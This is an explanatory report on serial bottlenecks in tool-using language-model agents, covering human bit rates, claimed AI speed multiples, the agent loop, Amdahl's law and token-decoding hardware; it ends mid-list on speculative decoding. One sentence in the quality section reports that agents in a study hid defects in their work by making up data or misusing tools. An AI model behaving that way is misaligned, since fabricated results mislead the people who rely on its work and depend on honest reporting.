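# Serial bottlenecks in language-model agents that use tools

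## The claimed advantage, and how a tool-using agent works

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece after another. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It searches the web, opens files or runs programs, reads the results, and repeats these steps until the task is complete. The most familiar kind is coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and repair software.

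A serial bottleneck is a stage of work that has to finish before the next one can start. A job made up of ten such stages takes at least as long as the ten combined, however many workers or processors are available. An old argument about how far AI will surpass people holds that a person with tools has a serial bottleneck inside the head, while an AI with the same tools has none. The argument depends partly on whether agents have such bottlenecks and how much these slow them down.

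### The argument in steps

1. Tools multiply what a mind can accomplish while the mind itself stays the same. A programmer with a compiler and a search engine gets through work that would have defeated a programmer of 1950, on the same kind of brain.
2. The person still has to steer the tools: choose what to search for, read what comes back, settle what to do next. All of that passes through a slow channel that handles one thing at a time, so past some point better tools add little.
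3. An AI has no such channel, or a far wider one.
4. The same tools should therefore multiply an AI's work far more than a person's.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives the best-known figure for the human channel, about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The paper's main example is a fast typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At 5 characters per word, that is 10 keystrokes a second.

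It would be natural to credit each keystroke with about 5 bits, since a keyboard has some 30 keys and 2 to the fifth power is 32. But English is very predictable, and a reader who has seen the start of a sentence can often guess the next letter. Measured by how much each letter resolves that the reader could not have guessed, English carries only about 1 bit per character. So:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

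Typists type far more slowly when the characters are random, because they rely on this predictability. Meister described the same result differently in an interview with The Transmitter, saying that the typist could produce any of roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and that picking one out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

Other activities have similar rates. In Zheng and Meister's survey, they range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with listening to English at about 13. Slow fingers do not seem to explain these rates. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record-holder took in the cube's 65 bits in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, before starting to solve it.

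If the fingers set the limit, a better keyboard would raise it. Elon Musk has justified Neuralink, a company that builds brain implants, by saying that people have "a bandwidth problem" and that fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, Musk would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would work just as well. They also describe the central stage of thought as strictly serial. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time, although a player who could consider them all at once would have a large advantage.

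Researchers disagree about what the bit rate measures. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that it counts only the choices that change the outcome of a task, so the muscle control behind a keystroke adds nothing to it, and a faster inner stream of plans remains possible. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei of Case Western Reserve University called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but thinks that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts the serial stage at tens of bits per second. The difference between 10 and 40 bits per second hardly matters if the claimed AI advantage is a factor of thousands, but it would remove most of a claimed tenfold advantage.

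The channel also has limited capacity. Working memory, the store of things a person can keep in mind and work on at one moment, holds about four items. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) cites the psychologist Nelson Cowan's 2001 estimate of three to five in young adults. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a debate over this limit, in which some researchers think there is no fixed number of slots and that each added item makes memory of the others less precise. On either view, someone who tries to keep ten facts in mind at once will get some of them wrong.

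### What people claim for AI

The part of the argument about humans is fairly well supported, but the part about AI has several versions. People tend to conflate them, even though they rest on different evidence and differ by a factor of a million.

The oldest argument for this advantage compares hardware. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, a difference of seven orders of magnitude. Bostrom concludes that brains are bad at computations with many sequential steps, because a brain can perform at most a hundred or so sequential operations in under a second. Elsewhere in the book, he imagines a simulated human brain that runs at 10,000 times biological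 speed. It writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon and sees a dropped teacup take hours to reach the carpet. Bostrom uses the teacup to show how fast such a mind would be, but the example also shows how long the mind would wait for anything outside itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares derive the figure of 10,000 more carefully in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. They start from transistors that switch billions of times a second and neurons that fire about a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least 10 million. They then assume, generously to the brain, that doing the work of one neural spike takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row, which reduces the ratio to 10,000. They offer this as a point about what physics permits, and it is of little use for judging existing systems. A language model does not imitate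 neurons spike by spike, and the researcher Ege Erdil objects to comparing clock speeds at all.

More recent writers mostly skip the neurons and give a multiple for the whole system:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) of millions of automated researchers, soon to run at more than 10 times human speed. The numbers depend in part on an assumption about how many tokens, the units in which models handle text, a person "thinks" in a given time.
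- *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has a fictional company run 200,000 copies of a model. Together they match 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up 30 times.
- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a range of roughly 10 to 100 times human speed for the "powerful AI" of *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026.

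Amodei qualifies the range by noting that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may hold the AI back. Later in the same essay, he describes AI systems that operate "hundreds of times faster than humans" but take only ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. These figures don't quite agree, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. Zheng and Meister expect something similar, writing of future machines with "cognition at kilobits/s", which would be at least a hundred times the human rate.

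In *AI 2027*, all the sped-up programmers together raise the company's overall rate of algorithmic progress by a factor of only 4, because other bottlenecks remain and extra coding labour brings diminishing returns. This figure is a judgement made for a scenario, but it comes from forecasters who expected very fast progress.

A trained model can also be copied onto as many machines as its owner can pay for, whereas a person takes decades to raise and train. The argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, rests mainly on this advantage. Forethought estimates that the cognitive labour available from AI grows more than twentyfold a year, and argues that a century's worth of technological progress could fit into ten years. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) extend the past decade's trends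 by ten years and get a ten-billionfold increase in effective computing power. For every AI instance that can run today, there could then be more instances than there are people on Earth.

Latency is the time one operation takes from start to finish, and throughput is the amount of work done per second across all the operations running at once. Running more copies of an agent increases throughput but does not necessarily reduce latency. If a data centre serves 1,000 users at 50 tokens a second each, its throughput is 50,000 tokens a second, but a user who needs a 1,000-token answer still waits 20 seconds. A thousand copies of an agent can repair a thousand unrelated bugs in the time one copy needs for one bug, but they cannot repair a single bug a thousand times sooner unless somebody can divide the work into a thousand independent pieces. The number of copies is therefore little help in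 predicting when a particular task will be finished.

### Inside the loop

To see where the time goes on a particular task, it helps to follow an agent through a small one. Anthropic, in the documentation for its agent software, uses the request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. (A test here is a short program that checks whether another program behaves as it should.) The work goes like this:

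1. The model takes in the request and writes out a command to run the tests. The surrounding software runs them and adds the output, three failures, to the record.
2. The model takes in the failures and asks for two files, the faulty program and its tests. The software adds their contents to the record.
3. The model writes a correction to the program and a command to run the tests again. This time all three pass.
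4. The model writes a short message to say that the bug is fixed. Because the message contains no further request for a tool, the loop ends.

Each request to run something outside the model is a tool call. A step is one run of the model together with the tool calls it makes, so the repair took four steps. This report avoids the word "turn" because Anthropic uses it for a single step, while OpenAI uses it for everything from a user's message to the final answer. The number of steps depends on what the agent has to find out. In Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a similar request names no file, so the agent has to search for the relevant files before it can open them.

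Within a step, the model reads and writes text as tokens, which average about four characters of English. It first processes the input, a stage called prefill. The whole input already exists, so the model can process many of its tokens at once. It then produces the output, a stage called decoding, one token at a time because each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

After decoding comes the tool, and after the tool comes the next step, which needs the tool's result as input. For an agent that works alone, the time for a task is therefore a plain sum over its steps:

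time for the task = sum over all steps of (prefill time + decoding time + tool time)

A little of this work can run in parallel. An agent can make several tool calls in one step, and Anthropic's software can run read-only calls, such as opening the two files above, at the same time. It runs commands and edits in sequence so that they do not interfere with one another.

Real requests vary widely in length. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 working sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The average request took 8.8 runs of the model, 10.8 tool calls and 4.3 minutes. The average is a poor guide to a typical request, because half of the requests needed two tool calls or fewer and one in a hundred needed 113 or more.

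In their data, the median step had about 119,000 tokens of earlier material, 875 new input tokens, and 214 output tokens. That is roughly a novel's worth of earlier text for each paragraph of output. The earlier material takes less time to process than its length suggests because, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, each new input begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the server can store its earlier computation and reuse it.

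The record of earlier material cannot grow indefinitely, because every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text, in tokens, that it can take into account at one time. Both input and output count towards this limit. In the repair of auth.ts, the window held everything: the request, the failures, both files, the correction and the second test run. When a longer job nearly fills the window, the software performs compaction, replacing the older part of the record with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the session may be lost in compaction.

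### Four suspected limits

Given this loop, an agent probably has at least one serial channel. At least four things could limit the agent, and each has a rough counterpart in a person.

Decoding resembles the single train of thought more closely than it may appear to, as a technical aside in *AI 2027* shows. A model computes each token by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Later tokens can draw on the intermediate results of earlier ones, but the top layers' results can reach the bottom layers only as a finished token. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most 16.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 100,000). Any chain of reasoning longer than the stack of layers has to pass through this narrow channel.

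Zhu and colleagues measured a median output speed of about 47 tokens a second for Claude models. At four characters to a token and 1 bit per character, the rate used for the typist, that is roughly 190 bits per second, or 19 times the typist's speed. If every token carried its full 16.6 bits, it would be about 780 bits per second, or 78 times. Both ratios fall within Amodei's range of 10 to 100, but they compare only writing speed. An agent that writes 19 times as fast but needs five times as many words to reach the answer loses most of its speed advantage.

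An agent waits about as long for a tool as a person does. A five-minute test suite takes five minutes whether an agent or a person starts it. This is the condition Amodei attached to the range, and Bostrom's teacup illustrates the same point.

The context window is usually treated as the agent's working memory. Anthropic describes it that way, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), and *The Cognitive Divergence* draws the same parallel starting from human memory. The comparison fits poorly on size, since human working memory holds four items and a context window holds a hundred thousand tokens or more. But *Model-Native Computing Architecture* also cites growing evidence that the context length a model can use effectively differs from the length it officially supports. There may also be a tighter limit within the window. Researchers look for one with n-back tests, a memory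 task from psychology, and the title of *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) asserts that it exists.

An early error can make the final result wrong even if every later step is correct, as in a long calculation. If the agent had misread the failures in auth.ts and changed the wrong function, the second test run would have exposed the mistake within a step, and the agent would have needed another trip round the loop to fix it. Much work has no such test, so a wrong turn can go unnoticed for fifty steps, and the time spent on them counts against the agent even if each one was quick. One remedy is to have a person check the result, but people read at 28 to 45 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's figures.

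## Setting up a fair comparison of an agent and a person

Speedup is the time a person needs for a task divided by the time an agent needs for it, when both use the same tools and produce work of the same quality. At a speedup of 4, an agent does a person's hour of work in fifteen minutes. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, define speedup similarly for computers, as the original running time divided by the improved running time.

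The comparison measures elapsed time for both the agent and the person, from receiving the task to having a usable result, including any time spent waiting for programs to finish. For the person, it makes sense to leave out nights and lunch breaks. An agent can finish a two-day job sooner by working through the night, but it would have this advantage even if it worked at human speed.

The person should have the same compilers, test suites and data as the agent, but no AI. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) compares AI systems with experts on 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations. It has reference results from experts who worked without AI and from experts who used it, whose times include prompting the AI, waiting for its output and correcting the result. A speedup measured against the AI-assisted experts would partly compare one AI with another. The paper uses the unassisted experts as its main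 reference so that neither the work nor its dollar value depends on a particular AI model.

### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to add a small feature to a program, including 6 minutes waiting for tests and builds (which turn source code into a program that can run). An agent does the same job in 40 steps. In each step it writes 500 tokens at 50 tokens a second and spends another 2.5 seconds reading new input and waiting for the network and the surrounding software. It needs the same tests and builds, which also take 6 minutes. These figures are invented, but 50 tokens a second is close to the 47 that Zhu and colleagues measured for Claude models.

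| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tokens (40 × 500 ÷ 50) | – | 400 s |
| Overhead (40 × 2.5 s) | – | 100 s |
| Thinking, reading and typing | 3,240 s | – |
| Waiting for builds and tests | 360 s | 360 s |
| Total | 3,600 s | 860 s |

speedup = 3,600 ÷ 860 = 4.2

Excluding waiting time, the agent works about 6.5 times as fast as the programmer (3,240 ÷ 500), but it finishes the whole job only 4.2 times as fast. The example assumes for now that the agent's result is as good as the programmer's and that nobody has to check it.

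### Figures that people mistake for speedup

Running more copies of an agent increases throughput without making each copy faster, so a fair comparison of speed uses equal numbers of agents and people. A company that runs 100 copies of this agent on 100 separate features has all of them after 860 seconds. One programmer would need 100 hours, which is 419 times as long. But 100 programmers would need only one hour, so the speedup is 4.2, the same as for one agent and one programmer.

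Cost is also separate from speed. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with human workers in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents cost 90.4% to 96.2% less, so the human workers cost roughly 10 to 26 times as much. The agents also delivered results 88.3% faster. If that means 88.3% less time, they were about 8.5 times as fast, so quoting the cost advantage as a speed advantage could overstate the speed advantage threefold.

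Hours of human work saved can mislead in either direction. Suppose the programmer in the example spends 3 minutes describing the feature to the agent and then turns to something else. The feature takes 3 minutes of human time instead of 60, a twentyfold saving, even though the agent needs more than 14 minutes to build it. An agent that took the full hour would finish no sooner than the programmer, a speedup of only 1, but would still save the programmer 57 minutes.

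Data on hours saved in real work are also hard to interpret because people change what they work on once they have an agent. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated time savings from records of work with coding agents. It warned that a tenfold saving on the tasks people do with AI probably does not mean ten times as much value, partly because people would otherwise have skipped some of those tasks. It also said that running more agents at once may raise the measured saving, in which case the figure partly reflects throughput. The research organisation Epoch AI similarly treats its own estimate of engineers' time savings as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

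Measures of output also don't show how fast an agent completes a task, because they describe people working with agents. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged (added to the shared version of a program) 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not amount to 8 times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Under standard economic assumptions, and assuming that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with the modelling.

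### Amdahl's law and the ceiling on speedup

In the invented task, the waiting turned a factor of 6.5 into one of 4.2. The general rule behind this is Amdahl's law. Take a job that lasts one unit of time, and let f be the share of it that gets faster, by a factor of k. The other part still takes 1 − f. The faster part now takes f/k. The new total is therefore (1 − f) + f/k, and dividing the old time by the new one gives the speedup S:

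S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

For the invented task, f is 0.9 and k is 6.48, so S = 1 / (0.1 + 0.139) = 4.2, as before.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 without an equation, as Hill and Marty note. He was defending computers with a single processor against designs in which many processors share a program. Under Amdahl's law, even if 99% of a program can run in parallel, 1,024 processors make it only 91 times faster, because the remaining 1% still runs on one processor. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that the law also sets an upper bound for teams of agents.

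As k grows, f/k shrinks towards zero, and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − f) without ever passing it. For an agent, the part that doesn't get faster includes at least the waiting. If a person spends a fraction w of the task waiting for tools that the agent must also wait for, then f is at most 1 − w, and so:

S ≤ 1/w

If the person's total time is T, the agent has to spend at least wT on the tools, so its speedup is at most T/(wT), or 1/w. In the invented task, w is 6/60, or 0.1, so the speedup can't exceed 10, however fast the model is.

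The next table shows how much difference the speed of thought makes at three levels of waiting, if the agent is k times as fast as the person at everything except waiting.

| Share of the person's time spent waiting | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Amodei's lower figure for powerful AI was 10 times human speed, and Yudkowsky and Soares derived a figure of 10,000 times from the physics of transistors. These figures differ by a factor of a thousand, but on a task that is 10% waiting, the resulting speedups differ by less than a factor of two. The dispute over how fast an AI could think therefore matters mostly for tasks with very little waiting, such as writing an essay from notes already at hand.

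It's easy to set w too low, because a programmer who keeps reading code while a build runs may hardly notice the wait. Suppose the builds and tests in the example took 12 minutes, and the programmer worked through half of that time. The programmer would notice only 6 minutes of waiting, but an agent that stops until each result arrives would wait for all 12, and the ceiling would be 5. So w should be the tool time that the agent cannot avoid, divided by the person's total elapsed time. An agent that needs fewer test runs than the person, or can do useful work during them, has a lower w and therefore a higher ceiling.

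John Gustafson objected in 1988 that Amdahl's law keeps the task fixed, whereas people with more computing power tend to take on larger problems, in which the part that can run in parallel is larger too. Something similar happens when programmers use agents to attempt work they would otherwise have left undone. The law's ceiling on speedup is therefore a poor forecast of what agents will contribute overall, but it still limits how much sooner a particular feature can be ready.

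### Dean's infinitely fast model

Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, applied this reasoning to agents in a conversation with Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, at Nvidia's GTC 2026 conference. Dean argued that even an infinitely fast model might cut latency only by a factor of two or three, because the tools would still take time to run. According to Computer Weekly (2026), he said that developers rarely worry about how long a C compiler takes to start, but that such delays will hold back agents that work much faster than people.

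The ceiling of 10 is consistent with Dean's factor of two or three because the ceiling compares the agent with a person, while Dean compared an infinitely fast model with the models that agents already use. In the invented task, the tools take 360 seconds, which is 10% of the person's hour but 42% of the agent's 860 seconds. If the writing and the overhead both took no time, the agent would finish in 360 seconds, 2.4 times as fast as before. It is already 4.2 times as fast as the person, so it would then be 10 times as fast. If only the writing took no time, the agent would be 1.9 times as fast as before.

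Dean's estimate also fits the measurements in *TomasuLLM* (2026), where tools took 35% and 40% of the elapsed time on two coding benchmarks. Those shares would limit the gain to a factor of between 2.5 and 2.9. But *SPORK* (2026) found that tools took 16% to 37% of the time on three other workloads, which would put the limit between 2.7 and 6.3.

The effect of the starting point is especially clear for small delays. If program startup took 80 of the 360 seconds in the example, it would account for 2% of the person's hour, a delay hardly anyone would bother to fix. The same delay would account for 9% of the agent's time, and 22% of the time with an infinitely fast model.

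Dally expects relatively big models to reach 10,000 to 20,000 tokens a second once Nvidia has cut the communication delays between its chips. At 10,000 tokens a second, the agent in the example would write for 2 seconds instead of 400 and finish the job in 462 seconds. It would write 200 times as fast but finish the job less than twice as fast, so its speedup over the person would rise from 4.2 to 7.8.

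Dean concluded that the tools themselves need a redesign, starting with coding tools and then business applications. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, similarly argued in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* that agents will use Excel, Photoshop and chip-design programs made for people, so all of these must become much faster. Nvidia sells the hardware for that, so Huang has a commercial interest in making it sound urgent, but the arithmetic supports his argument.

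In a fair comparison, the person also gets the faster tools. If builds and tests in the example took half as long, the person would finish in 57 minutes and the agent in 680 seconds. The speedup would rise from 4.2 to 5.0, and the ceiling from 10 to 19. Faster tools help the agent more because it spends a larger share of its time waiting for them.

### Judging quality and choosing tasks

The ratio of 8.5 from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* is not a speedup as defined here, because the agents' work was worse. The agents often hid the defects in their work by making up data or misusing advanced tools. A fast result with invented numbers may be worth less than no result, since someone has to find the problem before redoing the work.

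One way to make quality equal is to count the time it takes to fix bad results. *GDPval* (2025), the benchmark that supplied the 220 professional tasks in *Joules-to-GDP*, does this for several scenarios. In one, an expert asks a model to do the task, reviews the result and tries again if it is unsatisfactory. If no attempt is good enough, the expert does the task unaided. The models still showed the potential to save time and money, but the saving depends on how often they succeed as well as how fast they are.

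Unusable results can greatly reduce the speedup. Suppose that one in four of the invented agent's results is unusable, and that the programmer then does the whole job by hand. The average time for a usable result is 860 + ¼ × 3,600 = 1,760 seconds, not counting the time for checking. The speedup falls from 4.2 to 2.0, even though the agent works as fast as before.

Dropping the failures from the sample instead would bring the speedup back to 4.2, and measuring only tasks that the agent does well has the same effect. The result may be correct for those tasks, but it doesn't apply to the whole job they came from. If the agent can do half of a programmer's work at a speedup of 4.2 and none of the other half, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4.2), or 1.6, for the whole job.

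The safest course is to fix the list of tasks before running the agent. The public GDPval set has five tasks from each of 44 occupations, whether or not a given model is good at them. Selection bias is harder to avoid in experiments with people, because the participants also influence what gets measured. In an update on its studies of software developers, METR (2026) acknowledged selection problems and proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, to improve compliance.

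## Timing the model's output, one token after another

In the invented programming task, the agent writes 20,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second. This takes 400 of the task's 860 seconds, more than any other part. How much this time can be reduced depends on what limits the model's speed.

### Why a model reads faster than it writes

Reading is fast because the input already exists. The hardware can process all 1,000 tokens of a test report through the model's first layer at once, then through the second, and so on to the last, so the whole report takes only one pass through the model.

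Writing 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes through the model. The pass that produces token 501 needs token 500 as input, so it can't start until the previous pass has reached the top layer. More processors can shorten each pass, but the passes still have to run in sequence.

Most of the time in a pass goes on moving data. A model's weights are the numbers that training has set, and the hardware has to bring them from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, and these are the active weights. For a single stream of text, the memory therefore sets a limit:

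tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

A model with 50 gigabytes of active weights, on a chip that reads 8 terabytes a second from memory, can generate at most 8,000 ÷ 50 = 160 tokens a second. Storing each weight in half as many bytes would double the limit but might reduce quality. The formula slightly overestimates the limit, because the hardware also has to read the stored results for all the earlier text, which can run to many gigabytes in a long session.

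Reading is limited by arithmetic instead, since one load of the weights serves every token in the input. If each weight takes one byte, there are 50 billion of them, and each token needs about 100 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. At 5,000 trillion operations a second, the chip could read up to 50,000 tokens a second, about 300 times as fast as it writes.

For the median step in Zhu and colleagues' data, with 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens, this idealised chip would need less than 0.02 seconds to process the input and 1.3 seconds to generate the output. At about four bits per token, a person reading at Zheng and Meister's range of 28 to 45 bits per second would need 78 to 125 seconds for the same input. A model could therefore realistically take in text thousands of times faster than a person, though this comparison doesn't show how much of that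 text the model uses well.

The calculation assumes that the server has kept the results of its earlier work. The median step also had about 119,000 tokens of older material, and reprocessing it would take the chip at least 2.4 seconds, longer than writing the output. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two open-weight models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, on five sets of tasks. The server could reuse its stored results for 84.6% to 99.5% of the input tokens, and decoding took 91.0% to 98.6% of the model's time. They warn that many long sessions at once can overflow a server's memory, forcing it to repeat heavy computation. Unless that happens, the time a model takes is approximately the time it spends writing its output.

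### Sharing a chip and adding chips

A server that has loaded the weights to write a token for one user can use the same load to write a token for each of a hundred others. Operators use this technique, called batching, to get more output for the money they spend on a chip. With a hundred users in the batch, the chip above could in principle produce 16,000 tokens a second in total, although each user would still get at most 160. As the batch grows, the server spends more time on arithmetic and on the users' separate histories, so everyone's text slows down.

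Faster responses for each user therefore reduce total throughput. RCR Wireless' *Agents, inference and token economics* describes a chart that Jensen Huang showed at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, which plots a data centre's total output at fixed power against the speed of each response. According to weijinresearch, in *The Token Economy Has a Speed Problem China Can’t Yet Solve*, Huang expected prices to rise from a few dollars per million tokens at about 50 tokens a second to $150 per million at 800 or more. Even at that price, the 20,000 output tokens in the invented task would cost $3. Many employers would pay that to get an hour's worth of a programmer's work back a few minutes sooner.

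An operator can also split the model over several chips, so that each loads only part of the weights. With eight chips, the loading time in the example falls from 6.25 milliseconds per token to 0.78, and the memory limit rises to 1,280 tokens a second. But the chips have to exchange partial results at the end of every layer before any can continue. If the model has 100 layers and each exchange takes 10 microseconds, the exchanges add a millisecond per token, and the speed is about 560 tokens a second instead of 1,280. With 64 chips, suppose each exchange takes 20 microseconds because more chips have to exchange results. Loading then takes only 0.1 milliseconds per token, but the exchanges take 2, and the speed drops to about 480 tokens a second. The exchange times are invented, but Cerebras (2026), a company that makes very large AI chips, describes the same crossover, beyond which more hardware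 makes a model slower.

Bill Dally's target is 10,000 to 20,000 tokens a second. At 10,000, the 50-gigabyte model would need 500 terabytes a second of bandwidth, which would take 63 of the chips above. Those chips would have to finish all the loading, arithmetic and communication for each token in 100 microseconds, or one microsecond per layer if the model has 100 layers. According to Computer Weekly, Nvidia is trying to shorten the communication with simpler routers that carry 200 gigabits a second instead of 400 but pass data on in under 50 nanoseconds. It is also exploring memory stacked directly on top of the processor, which Dally expects to give ten times the bandwidth. Both are research projects, so the target is a forecast about future machines.

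Cerebras avoids much of the traffic by making each chip from a whole silicon wafer. Each wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory right beside its 900,000 cores, with a combined bandwidth of 21 petabytes a second. A model too big for one wafer is split across several, with whole layers on each, and only the intermediate results for the current token travel between them. With that bandwidth, the memory formula gives 420,000 tokens a second for the 50-gigabyte model, which is far too high as a forecast because a token passes through one layer at a time and can't use the memory beside all the others. Cerebras advertises up to 750 tokens a second for the model it serves to OpenAI's customers.

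### Erdil's objection to clock speeds

Ege Erdil's post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that clock speed, the basis of the oldest argument for fast AI, is almost no guide to how fast a language model works. A graphics chip's clock may tick every nanosecond, but every useful operation takes longer. Reaching even the nearest cache, a small store of fast memory, takes about 30 ticks. On Nvidia's A100, the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.

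Erdil then adds up the layers. A typical large model had perhaps 100 of them, each with at least two matrix multiplications that had to follow one another:

100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

At 20 milliseconds per token, a model can generate at most 50 tokens a second in a single stream of text. A chip can serve many requests during those 20 milliseconds, so its total output can exceed that limit.

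This was a fair estimate in 2024, but hardware has since exceeded it. Cerebras later ran Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B at 969 tokens a second with 16-bit weights. By the memory formula, a single chip that reads 8 terabytes a second would generate only about 10. Nvidia's hardware has also passed the estimate. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports that one agent generated 848 tokens a second on a rack of Nvidia chips, up from 596 on the same rack about a month before.

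The estimate's least reliable assumption was that each multiplication takes 100 microseconds. Multiplications have to be that long to keep the chip busy, but an operator who cares only about speed can leave most of the chip idle. At Erdil's own minimum of 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, or about 1,100 tokens a second. The estimate of 50 tokens a second therefore mostly reflected what was profitable to build and run.

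The complaint about clock speeds is much better supported. At 750 tokens a second, a processor with a one-gigahertz clock still runs about 1.3 million cycles for each token. Measuring how fast a model writes requires counting its forward passes and timing them.

An engineer who works on AI accelerators commented on the post that dedicated circuits, one for every connection in the network, could run a model about a million times as fast as a brain. The engineer estimated that doing this for a model the size of GPT-3.5 would take about 310,000 times the silicon in one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip of the time. The engineer did not expect anyone to build it, because slower machines that share their hardware earn more from the same silicon, and because the physical world would already limit the pace of research at much lower speeds.

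Erdil went further and wrote that models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense, because a brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, enough to run a language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. This comparison of computing capacity is a poor guide to how long anyone will wait for an answer, since no person produces text at anything like that rate. A reply in the same discussion estimates that a fast typist writes about one word a second and a model running at 50 tokens a second writes about 20. The reply's point was that this difference is tiny beside the ten or more orders of magnitude by which computers beat people at multiplying numbers, but writing 20 times as fast still makes the wait for an answer much shorter.

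### One model at two speeds

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs the model GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras wafers at up to 750 tokens a second. That is up to 14 times the standard speed, which must then be around 54 tokens a second. According to Cerebras, the two versions use the same weights, precision and reasoning settings and differ only in hardware, so comparing them is close to a controlled experiment on writing speed.

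Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) reports that the fast version finished a sample of tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, 5.6 times as fast as the standard one. Cerebras ran the test on 31 July with the model at medium reasoning effort inside Codex. It matched the sample for quality, so the gain shouldn't come from worse work. Cerebras sells the hardware and chose the sample, and nobody else appears to have repeated the test.

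Why 5.6 and not 14? If the hardware sped up only the decoding, Amdahl's law gives the share f of the original time that decoding took:

f = (1 − 1/5.6) ÷ (1 − 1/14) = 0.885

Decoding took at least 88% of the time on these tasks. If decoding were instant, they would finish at least 1/(1 − 0.885), or 8.7, times as fast as on the standard service. Both figures are minimums because the 14-fold speedup in decoding is a maximum. If the model decoded only 10 times as fast during the test, decoding took 91% of the time, and making it instant would speed up the tasks about 11 times. The calculation also counts as decoding anything else that the new hardware made faster, such as reading the input, but Yuan and colleagues' figures suggest that this part is small.

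The model's share of the time is higher than in the coding benchmarks in *TomasuLLM*, where it was at most 65%. GDPval tasks produce documents such as legal briefs and financial models, and an agent drafting a brief has no slow test suite to wait for.

Cerebras also reports that the fast version completed successful work 6.9 times faster on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but it doesn't name the baseline. If the baseline is again standard GPT-5.6 Sol, decoding took at least 92% of the time. A higher share than on GDPval makes sense, because the model does little except reason on this exam. However, Cerebras's earlier test on the same exam compared the fast version with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which took 78 hours and 27 minutes over the 2,500 questions, against the fast version's 11 hours and 11 minutes. The GDPval figure is safer to use, because two models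 can write very different amounts before answering, and a ratio between their times can't be used to work out how much of the time went on decoding.

OpenAI expects the faster service to change how its own researchers work. They commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning, and the company expects them to get through several such rounds in a working day. That will happen where most of the night was spent generating the model's output, but a faster model will save little time where the experiments themselves ran until morning.

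### Guessing several tokens ahead

Faster hardware shortens each pass. Speculative decoding, a widely used technique, gets more than one token out of a pass. It depends on the difference between reading and writing:

1. A small, fast draft model writes the next few tokens, say four, one after another.
2. The large model reads all four in a single pass and works out, at each position, what it would have written itself.
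3. The software keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that the large model would not have written, and throws away the rest.
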